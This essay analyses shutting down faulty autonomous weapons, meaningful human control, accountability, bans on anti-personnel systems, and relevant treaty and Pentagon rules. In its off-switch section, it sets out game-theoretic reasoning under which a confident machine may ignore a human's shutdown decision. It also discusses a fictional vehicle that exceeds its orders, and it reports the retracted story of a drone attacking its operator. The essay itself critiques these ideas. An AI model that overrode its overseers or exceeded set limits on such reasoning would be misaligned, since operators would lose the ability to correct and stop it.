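| Weapon | Value (V) | Loss if it stays active (L) | Destroy if the chance that deactivation fails is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap attack drone | 0.01 | 1 | 1% |
| Air-defence battery | 4 | 10 | 40% |

The battery could do ten times as much harm as the drone but is worth 400 times as much, so its owner should accept a much larger risk that deactivation will fail.

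This comparison assumes that the owner gets only one attempt. If the owner can try deactivation, see whether it worked and destroy the weapon if it didn't, L shrinks to the harm done between the failed deactivation and the weapon's destruction. The battery's crew can check that the power is off. Scharre notes that the human-supervised autonomous weapons in use when he wrote were on crewed ships, vehicles and bases, so people had physical access to them. Their owners should rarely need to destroy them. The operator of a drone 50 km away may lose contact before learning whether the deactivation order worked, so they have a stronger reason to destroy the drone immediately.

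A weapon that its operators can no longer control can also cause a large loss without firing again. John Borrie, a United Nations disarmament researcher, compared such a weapon to a "mad guard dog", according to Scharre. Friendly troops would have to stay away from it, much as they would from a minefield. If it were blocking the only road to the air base, destroying it might be worthwhile even if it had never hit anyone by mistake.

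### Should a weapon ever overrule its operator?

In the threshold model, human error is a reason to shut a weapon down. It could also be a reason to let the machine ignore the human. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a simple mathematical game to study whether a robot should let a human switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

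If the human always decides correctly, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the alternatives, because the human blocks only harmful actions. Waiting loses value as the human makes more mistakes. Suppose shooting down an enemy missile is worth 10, shooting down a friendly aircraft is worth -20, and holding fire is worth 0. Suppose also that the human is equally likely to misjudge either target.

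| Chance that the target is a missile | Value of firing immediately | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Waiting is best if the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 4% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 40% | −8 | 4 | 25% |

When the battery's confidence is 98 per cent, even a good supervisor is more likely to spoil a correct shot than to prevent a wrong one, but at 80 per cent a fairly poor supervisor still helps. If the supervisor's error rate is above the limit, the battery should fire immediately in the first two cases and hold fire in the third.

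Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general version. They assume that the robot's estimate of an action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the next best choice is then

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C).

E[π′] measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its true value rises, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot should therefore wait for the human's decision if it is uncertain and the human responds sensibly to what is at stake, but not if it is confident and the human often overrules it for no good reason. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

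Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies accepts correction more readily but does less useful work, so designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a similar trade-off, in which too much uncertainty makes a robot too inefficient to be useful, while too little gives it less reason to let an irrational human switch it off.

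These results don't justify letting a suspect battery ignore its crew, because its confidence may be part of the fault. A battery that classifies a friendly jet as a missile with 98 per cent confidence would follow the first row of the table and shoot it down. The model of human error also makes a favourable assumption about people, that they mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. The crew that shot down the Tornado made their mistake when two lives depended on it. The crew may also have information that the battery lacks, such as that a friendly aircraft is due to land, which is a reason to keep the off switch even when the machine is usually more accurate. The story that a US Air Force drone attacked its operator in a simulation in 2023 isn't evidence either way. According to PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all*, the officer who told the story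 later called it a thought experiment that the Air Force had never run.

### Courses between full operation and full shutdown

A crew can often reduce the harm from a faulty battery without giving up all of its protection. The table compares losses under several options in the moderate attack, where a is 10 and D is 0.7. It assumes that a faulty battery still defends the base, and it uses invented effects for each option.

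| Option | Assumed effect | Expected loss if q is 3% | If q is 12% | If q is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic mode | Nobody stops wrong shots | 0.30 | 1.20 | 3.00 |
| Automatic mode with supervision | Prevents half the loss from wrong shots, but r is 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 1.70 |
| Manual mode | Prevents 80 per cent of that loss, but r is 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Narrower target set, with supervision | Also removes 80 per cent of wrong shots and a fifth of the protection | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
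| Half the batteries off, the rest supervised | Halves wrong shots and keeps 70 per cent of the protection | 0.43 | 0.65 | 1.10 |
| Full shutdown | No wrong shots and no defence | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Manual mode is better than both supervised automatic fire and full shutdown at 12 per cent, but not at 3 or 30 per cent. In a mass raid, its slower firing could easily do more harm than the mistakes it prevents would have done.

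Narrowing the target set does best at both higher levels of suspicion, but only because the example assumes that the crew knows roughly what kind of mistake the battery makes. If the restriction prevented only a fifth of wrong shots, the expected loss at 12 per cent would be 0.78, and full shutdown would be better. The losses of 2003 show how easily a restriction could fail to prevent the next wrong shot. After a Patriot mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, commanders could have barred the batteries from engaging anti-radiation missiles but still let them engage ballistic ones. That would have prevented the same mistake and kept most of the defence. It would not have saved Lieutenant White's F/A-18 on April 2, because the Patriots that destroyed it were responding to an apparent ballistic missile.

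The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases, automatically creates a "Do Not Engage Sector" around each friendly aircraft, and an operator confirms every target before the system fires. Scharre considers this close to ideal because the computer tracks aircraft more precisely than a person could, while the operator can respond to surprises. But the sector presumably protects only aircraft that the system recognises as friendly. It might not have protected the Tornado, whose identification equipment had failed, and the operator would have been the only safeguard.

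Switching off half the batteries helps only if the remaining half provide more than half of the protection, which is plausible if their coverage overlaps. If each battery protected a separate area, the expected loss would be halfway between that of supervising all of them and that of shutting all of them down, so one of those two options would always be at least as good. Partial shutdown works much better when the owner knows which units are faulty. Only one of Knight's eight servers was faulty at first, and disconnecting it would have stopped the runaway orders while the other seven kept working.

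Backup defences make a full shutdown less harmful. Suppose the air base has a second air-defence system that would replace 60 per cent of the protection lost when the battery is off. D falls from 0.7 to 0.28 and r from 0.2 to 0.08, since the backup would also catch some of the missiles that supervisors wrongly let through. If supervisors prevent half the loss, the threshold for shutting the battery down falls from 10 to 4 per cent, so the crew can act on a much weaker suspicion.

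The backup has to work when the main system fails. At Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut the main power supply and the tsunami it caused disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators. An air base's backup could likewise fail along with the suspect battery if both used the same radar picture, identification software or power supply. Even an independent backup may not stop the same threats as the battery. A gun with a much shorter range might stop most drones but few ballistic missiles, so a crew expecting ballistic missiles that night should not count on it for 60 per cent of the protection.

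## Why should a human make the decision at all?

In the model for shutting down the air base's battery, the only benefit of supervisors is the wrong shots they prevent. If a future battery made so few mistakes that its crew did more harm than good, the crew would have no part in the decision under this model. Many people think a human should decide anyway. They argue that people judge context better than machines, that somebody must answer for a killing, that killing by machine violates human dignity, and that the delay humans add keeps fighting from escalating.

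Christof Heyns (2017), a former UN expert on unlawful killings, separated the question "can they do it?" from "should they do it?" Engineers can in principle overcome an objection about what machines are able to do, but not an objection to machines doing it at all. If weapons became more accurate than people, some of the four arguments would therefore weaken much more than others.

### Judging the context

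The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Its position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), gives examples of how hard it can be to tell whether someone is a lawful target. A soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder a rifle. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, while others treat it as a request to talk. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base remains protected if the motive is personal gain, but becomes a lawful target while stealing them for the enemy.

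People get such cases wrong too, so the argument holds only if they are better at these judgements than machines, and stay better. Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that people respond to situations in ways nobody can write down as rules. If anyone could, they say, engineers would probably have coded those abilities into machines already. This inference looks weak, because machines can learn abilities that nobody has written down as rules. An image classifier, for example, learns to recognise a tank from examples. Human judgement might likewise be learnable even if it can't be codified, although good examples of mercy under fire would be scarce.

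Wood and Rebera are more convincing when they separate identifying a lawful target from deciding whether to attack it. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell declined to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, although the law allowed it. A weapon that identified the man correctly and fired would have made no factual error, so better accuracy alone would not have spared him. This part of the argument would still hold if machines became more accurate, but the part about telling soldiers from civilians would not.

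### A platoon's mistake in Afghanistan

Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon, argues from experience that people should keep the decision to kill in close ground combat. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in the mountains of Khowst in August 2009, when his platoon had been fighting for 20 hours. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised the team to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. A gunshot wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

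This case counts against the accuracy of human judgement, because a trained leader with air support, good communications and several consistent reports still made the wrong decision. Ramos concedes that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but wants such software to inform the decision rather than make it. A single case can't show how often platoon leaders make this mistake, or whether a machine in the same position would make it more or less often.

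The account is better evidence about responsibility. Ramos immediately told a superior that the decision and the responsibility for it were his. The wounded men knew who had given the order and could ask why, which they couldn't have done with a machine.

Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where he thinks sensors can easily tell objects apart. The Patriot losses of 2003, which happened in the open sky, suggest that he overestimates what machines can do there.

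### Who answers for a mistaken killing?

Suppose the air base's drone mistakes a family's lorry for a missile launcher and kills everyone inside, although the drone's owner followed every procedure. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked whom we could fairly blame for such deaths. The programmers may have warned that the drone would sometimes err, the commander did not choose the lorry, and punishing the drone would be meaningless. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) traces this "responsibility gap" to Andreas Matthias's earlier argument that nobody can be responsible for what a learning machine does if nobody can predict it.

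*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which covers teams of people and drones in emergencies, divides the gap into four types. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can give a moral explanation, nobody who can explain the event to the public, or nobody in a position to prevent the harm. Good records would help with the explanations, and giving a named officer the authority and means to stop the drone would help with prevention. Neither would necessarily mean that someone deserves blame.

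*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) describes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's proposal for "war torts", which would hold the state responsible because there may be no individual who had the necessary intent. A victim's family could then seek redress without proving any particular officer guilty.

Sparrow also seems to underestimate how much the commander chose. If tests showed that the drone misidentifies one lorry in 100, a commander who sends it over a busy road knowingly accepts a risk to the people there. We can hold the commander responsible for taking that risk even though he or she didn't select the lorry. The case for holding the commander responsible is weaker if the software fails in a way no test had suggested.

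Putting a person in the loop can make the problem worse by creating a "moral crumple zone," in which the nearest operator is blamed for a failure of the whole system. It is easy to find someone to punish, but that doesn't show the person had control. After the loss of Lieutenant White's F/A-18, an Army board recommended reprimanding an officer for not aborting missiles that reached the jet within seconds.

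A more accurate weapon would cause fewer deaths, but each one would still raise the question of who is responsible. Greater accuracy therefore would not defeat the argument that a human should decide so that someone can be held responsible. That argument would be much weaker if a state accepted liability for all the deaths.

### Does killing by machine violate dignity?

The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that taking a life is legitimate only if a person has considered the reasons for doing so. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* credits Asaro with the objection that autonomous weapons fail to respect human dignity, and Heyns also thought they might violate a right to dignity. A machine that matches someone to a target profile can't appreciate what that person's death would mean. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, concludes that such weapons could not respect dignity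 even if they protected human life adequately. In *The machines must not choose who dies*, Owuamanam (2026) likewise sets accuracy aside and says the decision requires a conscience. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called machines that take lives without human control "morally repugnant".

*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends that campaigners emphasise dignity because better technology can't resolve objections based on it. Campaigners who talk only about protecting civilians also imply that using machines to kill soldiers is acceptable as long as no civilian is harmed.

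The objection is too broad if it condemns every death that nobody considered individually, since artillery crews often kill people they never see. A defender of the objection can reply that the gunners at least decided to fire at that place and time, but that decision shows much less respect than weighing the value of a particular life. Human Rights Watch also relies on people's natural resistance to killing, which soldiers can lose in rage or through training.

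Requiring a human decision could also lead to more deaths. Suppose that in one operation people would mistakenly kill ten civilians and machines would kill five. Leaving the decision to people would result in five more deaths, and those five civilians might reasonably care more about surviving than about who made the decision. The dignity argument applies however accurate machines become, but the more they improve, the more lives would be lost by following it. It is most persuasive when the owner could wait or attack in another way without losing many lives.

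### Delay as a brake on escalation

The ICRC lists escalation among the dangers of autonomous weapons. Suppose two hostile states have missile launchers that automatically fire back when their sensors detect a launch. A false alarm makes one of them fire, the other side detects a real missile and responds, and both may have fired several times before either government knows what happened. If each launch triggers another with probability p, then

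expected launches = 1 ÷ (1 − p).

If each launch has a 99 per cent chance of triggering another from the opposing side, a single false alarm leads to 100 launches on average, provided neither side runs out of missiles. If people had to approve each response and refused half the time, the average would fall to about two. These figures are invented, but they show why a pause can matter even if the people using it are not especially wise. Stanislav Petrov had minutes to doubt his computer's missile warning in 1983, and a five-second trading pause seems to have been enough to steady the futures market in 2010.

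Better sensors would make the first false alarm less likely, but they would not stop the exchange once it began, because every later warning would be correct. This argument therefore holds even for more accurate machines, though it applies mainly to attacks and retaliation. Shooting down an incoming missile hurts nobody if the missile is real, and may give leaders more time to decide whether to strike back. People can also escalate by themselves, as the captain of the Vincennes did by approving the attack on an airliner. The evidence that people would stop an escalation consists largely of analogies and a few near misses, so nobody can say how often they would succeed.

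### The case for letting machines decide

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robots could eventually behave more ethically in battle than soldiers. A robot feels no fear or anger and doesn't seek revenge. It also has less need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it has confirmed its target.

The loss of the Tornado in 2003 partly supports this argument, because the Patriot crew fired to protect themselves when waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. An uncrewed battery could have waited, risking only equipment if no one was nearby. But the computer had misidentified the aircraft in the first place, and an owner might well program an expensive battery to shoot early. A machine would also feel no pity, and it could refuse an order to massacre civilians only if its designers had given it that ability.

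In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) responded to Human Rights Watch's 2012 call for a complete ban on autonomous weapons. They argued that a ban was unnecessary because existing law would prohibit some of these weapons and restrict the use of others. They also saw practical reasons to use them. A single Predator drone needed at least 55 people by some estimates, an enemy could jam its communications link, and human operators might be too slow for future battles. They warned that a ban based on speculation could prevent states from developing weapons that would harm fewer civilians.

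They also called a ban premature because no such weapon had gone beyond the design stage, but events in Ukraine have since made that reason outdated. Their point about saving civilians remains important, but neither side can settle it because nobody has published a comparison of wrong attacks by autonomous weapons and by people in similar battles. Existing law also restrains commanders less if nobody can establish what a weapon detected and why it fired, as may have happened in the test near Chasiv Yar. Human Rights Watch (2016) still maintained that only an absolute ban would address all of its concerns.

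### Certifying the weapon instead of approving each shot

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) that the most meaningful human decision is often the choice of target, made well before anyone fires. In 1999 planners supplied the wrong coordinates for a warehouse in Belgrade, and an American bomb destroyed part of the Chinese embassy about 500 yards away, killing three journalists. The pilot's control over the bomb's release did not correct the planners' mistake.

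In 1994, American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation counted 130 contributing human errors. Cummings uses the case to argue that human control at the moment of firing often means deciding under stress with poor information.

Under this proposal, a senior person would certify that a target is legitimate and state under what conditions. Testers would separately certify that the weapon identifies its target and responds to surprises better than people do in similar circumstances. If a weapon passed, Cummings believes we would be obliged to use it. The proposal would also end American weapons manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents, which would help close the responsibility gap. In 2019 Cummings considered machine vision far too unreliable for moving targets,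 but that assessment is dated and the proposal doesn't depend on it.

Proving that a weapon is good enough is difficult. To be 95 per cent confident that it misidentifies fewer than one target in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without an error. An update to the classifier could make those results obsolete. The enemy would also look for situations the testers had left out, whereas ordinary safety testers don't have to plan for an opponent who is trying to make the product fail.

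Even a sound certificate could permit more harm. If a weapon made half as many mistakes per attack as people but made attacks so easy that its owner launched ten times as many, it would make five times as many mistakes overall. A certificate should therefore limit where and how often the owner uses the weapon, and expire when the software or the enemy's tactics change. A commander also can't learn from a certificate that an ambulance has just entered the target area, so certification works better as an addition to human control than as a replacement for it.

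### What makes human control meaningful?

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to explain what control requires beyond a person's presence. They build on "guidance control", an idea from the debate about free will, and set two conditions.

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances.
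- **Tracing:** its actions trace back to at least one person who understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility.

*Many roads lead to Rome*, a study of physicians' attitudes to medical AI, quotes the original requirement that tracking be demonstrable and verifiable. A weapon that spares civilians only because none were present doesn't meet this requirement. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a system may respond perfectly to the nearest person's reasons while ignoring those of people further away. For example, a drone might destroy a launcher near a hospital because its operator wants it to, despite a government policy against such strikes.

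Neither condition requires a person to approve every shot. The air base operator, for example, faces four fast missiles and has two seconds for each. If the display would show a friendly jet with the same symbol as a missile, the operator will approve the shot either way, so the approval adds nothing to tracking. Tracing may also fail if the operator doesn't know how the computer classifies objects. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* similarly calls the mere presence of an operator too loose a requirement.

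Two seconds might still be enough for someone who has studied the airspace for ten minutes and only needs to check whether a track is on the route friendly aircraft are using. Their control then comes mainly from that preparation and from having information that can change the decision.

Limits set an hour before launch have the opposite weakness. The commander has time to learn how the drone works, study the area and take legal advice, so tracing can be strong. But the drone can respond only to reasons that somebody anticipated. Suppose civilian vehicles enter a target area on a road at random, on average once every half hour. The chance that at least one arrives is about 0.1 per cent within two seconds, but 86 per cent within an hour. If the target area is a stretch of sea where a civilian vessel arrives on average once every 100 hours, the chance within an hour is only 1 per cent. The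 same limits can therefore nearly meet the tracking condition at sea but fail it on the road.

The delay also affects who answers for the result. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) warns that in cyber operations, a gap between authorisation and attack lets a commander disclaim knowledge of what the system did. The ICRC's remedy is to treat each attack as beginning when a person activates the weapon. The commander would then have to judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, wherever and whenever it operates. Not knowing that this particular vehicle would arrive would be a poor excuse if similar vehicles arrive every half hour. Judging in advance doesn't remove the legal duty to cancel an attack when circumstances change, and nobody can cancel one without a working link.

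### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) think that requiring close human control defeats the purpose of an autonomous system. They want to borrow from mission command, in which a military leader explains the purpose and limits of a task and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. The commander would remain responsible, but the whole unit's training, rules and procedures would provide the control. They also reject the claim that there is a responsibility gap, because a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's deployment. We can use that chain to find the people who might be responsible, but we can't tell from it whether any of them deserves blame for a failure nobody foresaw.

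Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a fictional uncrewed vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly concealed route and tells the vehicle to report any detour that would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander later approves. Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success because the vehicle exceeded its limit to fulfil the commander's purpose.

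That flexibility makes sense for an ambulance but would be dangerous in a weapon. A drone that interpreted its orders the same way might leave its permitted area to pursue a launcher because its commander wanted the launcher destroyed. Human subordinates can sometimes depart from orders, partly because they can understand why a limit exists and answer for crossing it. Hepworth and colleagues themselves accept that mutual trust doesn't extend to machines.

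The term "meaningful human command" usefully describes how people can govern a weapon by setting limits in advance, but the limits on using force would have to be absolute. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* proposes a safer division of labour, in which people control the mission's purpose, its boundaries and any morally significant classifications, but not every drone movement. At the air base, the crew would decide what evidence is enough to classify an aircraft as hostile, and the computer would calculate the interception.

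### A missile, a tank and a person

The four arguments have very different force depending on the target.

| Argument | Intercepting a missile | Striking a tank | Attacking a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge context better | Weak, unless the object may be an aircraft | Moderate, since the crew may be surrendering or civilians may be nearby | Strong, since a person can become protected within seconds |
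| Someone must answer | Matters if the weapon hits something else | Matters for the crew and bystanders | Matters for every death |
| Killing by machine violates dignity | Does not apply to the missile | Disputed, since the weapon targets a vehicle but kills the people inside | Applies fully |
| Delay limits escalation | Weak | Strong in a crisis, weaker in open war | Strong in a crisis, weaker in open war |

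For missile defence, the main reason to want a human decision is the risk of misidentification. But the people under attack also have a claim to protection, so if a person can't decide in time, letting the battery fire may be the more humane choice.

Recognising a tank is easier than judging whether it is right to attack it. The ICRC considers autonomous attacks less risky when the target is military by nature, such as a tank, radar or warship. A tank remains a military vehicle, whereas a civilian bus that has carried soldiers may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon strikes it. But a tank usually has people inside, and a machine that recognises the tank perfectly may not notice that they are trying to surrender.

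### Should states ban weapons that target people?

On December 3, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, 2026) called for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The month before, states had failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty (ICRC, 2026). The draft they had been discussing contained no such ban.

That August, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed wording to prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers. A large swarm might keep attacking until nobody was left alive. Police forces could also adopt the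 weapons, although the law lets them use force only as a last resort, and criminals or armed groups could acquire them. The ICRC's position paper draws on the history of anti-personnel mines, which many states banned after trying to regulate them.

One objection is that an artillery shell can't recognise surrender either. The ICRC can answer that circumstances change less before a shell lands than while a drone searches for a target for an hour, but that answer doesn't justify banning a drone that attacks within seconds of a person's last look at the area.

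Schmitt and Thurnher's argument about saving lives also applies here. If a weapon could recognise surrender more reliably than frightened soldiers do, a permanent ban might lead to more deaths on both sides. The ICRC's position paper leaves ethics outside its scope, so its legal reasoning depends largely on what machines can't reliably do. The title of the December post makes a broader moral claim, which would still apply to a better machine. A state that accepted only the legal reasoning could support a ban until a weapon passes a demanding test. Every state would then have a reason to exaggerate its test results.

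A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be hard to enforce because the same drone could hunt tanks with one program and people with another. The ICRC's position paper presents the ban as preventive, on the basis that armed forces use autonomous weapons against objects and not people. If Alexander Kokhanovskyy's account of the Chasiv Yar test is true, that is no longer entirely correct. *Targeting people* (2019), by the British campaign group Article 36, supports a ban but argues that it would not be enough, since other autonomous weapons raise urgent concerns too.

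A ban is hardest to justify when the attackers are soldiers on foot. Schmitt and Thurnher note that South Korea had begun developing autonomous armed robots to patrol its border with the North. If attackers were about to overrun the air base, switching off such a robot could get the defenders killed. But soldiers on foot approach far more slowly than missiles, so a person would usually have time to approve each shot.

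A ban on anti-personnel systems is easier to justify than a rule requiring human approval for every engagement. The objections from context and dignity are strongest when the target is a person, and an attacker can often wait or use another weapon. A drone that hunts people should therefore disable its warhead when its operators lose meaningful control, even if it seems to be working properly. That rule would be too strict for the air base's battery, because shutting it down whenever a supervisor is too slow could get everyone on the base killed.

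## What do law and military policy require?

No treaty requires an autonomous weapon to disable itself when its operators lose control of it. Older treaties contain rules of this kind for sea mines, torpedoes, landmines and some cluster munitions, and several are more precise than anything in the recent drafts on autonomous weapons.

### Weapons that must already disable themselves

The oldest rule is in the eighth Hague Convention of 1907, which allows a navy to lay an unanchored contact mine only if the mine becomes harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless if it misses.

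The one-hour limit is the closest thing in treaty law to a rule on lost-link behaviour, because the hour starts when a person loses control. An hour would be far too long for a drone. In the earlier example, the air base's drone mistook about one civilian lorry for a launcher in that time. A mine only drifts with the current, so it comes near far fewer possible victims.

In 1996 states set standards for landmines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. These are in Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that regulates particular types of weapon. No more than 10 per cent of scattered anti-personnel mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a self-deactivation feature as a backup, and the two together must leave no more than one mine in 1,000 working after 120 days. If the two fail independently, then

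share still working = self-destruction failure rate × backup failure rate.

Out of 10,000 mines, the standards allow up to 1,000 to remain dangerous after a month and up to ten after four months. Mines that only just meet the first standard therefore need a backup that fails no more than 1 per cent of the time.

The protocol is looser about scattered anti-vehicle mines. It requires them to have a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a backup, but only "to the extent feasible", and it sets no percentages or deadlines for them.

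The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions, but exempts a weapon that meets five conditions. It must contain fewer than ten submunitions, each weighing more than four kilograms and designed to detect and engage a single target. Each submunition must also have an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivation feature. The CBU-105's 40 munitions would be enough to disqualify it. The United States has not joined the convention.

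The condition about detecting a single target in effect favors autonomy. The states that wrote it preferred a submunition that looks for one vehicle over one that explodes wherever it lands, provided the first kind disables itself if it finds nothing. That is a sensible model for a drone that searches for launchers. But all these rules deal with weapons that have missed, drifted away or stayed behind, so they don't help an owner whose weapon still works but is attacking the wrong things.

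### The duty to call off an attack

International humanitarian law has a more general rule in Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. An attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does. The same applies if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If the air base's crew learn that they are about to shoot at an airliner, they must hold fire. If an interceptor is already in flight, they must abort it if they can.

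This duty covers civilians and others with legal protection, not an army's own forces, so it would not have obliged commanders to stop the Patriots after one shot down the Tornado. Rules against fratricide come from each country's own military policy.

The article also leaves unclear what the duty requires when nobody can stop the weapon, because it does not specify to whom the mistake must become apparent. On a narrow reading, an operator who has lost contact with a drone breaks no rule by failing to recall it, just as gunners break none when they cannot recall a shell. On a broader reading, an attacker can't escape the duty by choosing a weapon that nobody can call off.

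Another part of Article 57 gives the broader reading some support because it requires attackers to take all feasible precautions when they choose their weapons. If a commander wants to search a busy road and has two drones, only one of which can receive an abort order, the commander should use that one unless there is a good military reason not to. The choice would matter much less over an empty stretch of sea.

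Commanders must account for a known fault before anyone fires, because people who plan an attack have a legal duty to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. A commander who knows that an air-defense battery has been misidentifying airliners as missiles, and still leaves it in automatic mode, would struggle to show that they had met this duty. Switching to manual mode or narrowing the target set would be enough, without a full shutdown, if that reliably kept the battery from firing at airliners.

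Russia and Ukraine have joined Additional Protocol I, but the United States, Israel and Türkiye have not. The ICRC considers the duty to cancel an attack part of customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the treaty.

### What the Pentagon requires of its weapons

American policy has more detailed rules on designing weapons that people can stop. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon's design to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. It does not require a human in the loop to approve every shot, since it sets out how officials can approve weapons that engage targets without further operator input. A commander can exercise judgement earlier, by deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon.

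Testers must show that the weapon works as expected against "adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures. A drone that passed its tests against unpainted trucks might not meet this standard if the enemy could repaint its trucks in an afternoon. Before the military fields a weapon that needs senior review, officials must also verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The crew can then hold fire while engineers change the software and return the weapon to service without a long shutdown. The directive sets no maximum error rate or deadline for the correction, but it makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

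The weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and area that match what its commander and operators intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. A jammed drone can't get that input, so it may continue within its time and area limits but must stop when it reaches either one.

The directive mentions lost communications only in its definition of failure, as "communications degradation". The previous version, from 2012, required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be designed so that, if communications failed, they could engage only targets that a person had already selected. Dropping this rule may make little practical difference, because a drone designed to start choosing its own targets when jammed has an autonomous mode. It would therefore lose the exemption from senior review that applies to semi-autonomous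 weapons.

### Which weapons escape senior review

Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research the first time and the under secretary for acquisition the second. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those in the earlier approval.

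Four groups of weapons are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, if they select only materiel targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, with the same limit on targets
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

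The air base's battery falls into the second group. "Materiel" means military equipment, which normally includes aircraft even when people are inside them, so the exemption covers a weapon that could kill a friendly pilot. Relaxing the rules here seems odd given the Patriot's record. The Pentagon probably does so because people may die while officials deliberate over a missile defence, and because crews are usually close enough to intervene. The exemption removes only the senior review, so the battery still has to meet the directive's requirements for testing, training and legal review.

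The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for any weapon if there is an urgent military need. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of such waivers. An earlier act requires the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons.

The 2023 directive still appears to be in force as of December 2026, though a change could take time to become public because the law requires notice only to congressional committees. The June 2026 presidential memorandum bars companies from disabling deployed AI models but does not limit commanders.

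### A requirement to have an off switch

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and the directive applies them to weapons. The "governable" principle requires AI systems to have "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The directive also requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a system's functions.

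These rules require designers to provide an off switch but do not specify when a commander should use it. They set no threshold like the one in the model for shutting down the air base's battery. "Disengage" could also mean breaking off one attack while the rest of the weapon keeps working, so a command to hold fire might satisfy the rules. The rules also do not require the switch to work during jamming.

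The directive addresses the danger that an enemy will use the switch by requiring designers to include protection against tampering and cyber-attack, appropriate to the harm that unauthorised interference could cause. It leaves designers to decide how to balance the risk that a weapon fails to stop when it should against the risk that it stops when it should not. If the weapon is exempt from senior review, no senior Pentagon official has to examine that decision.

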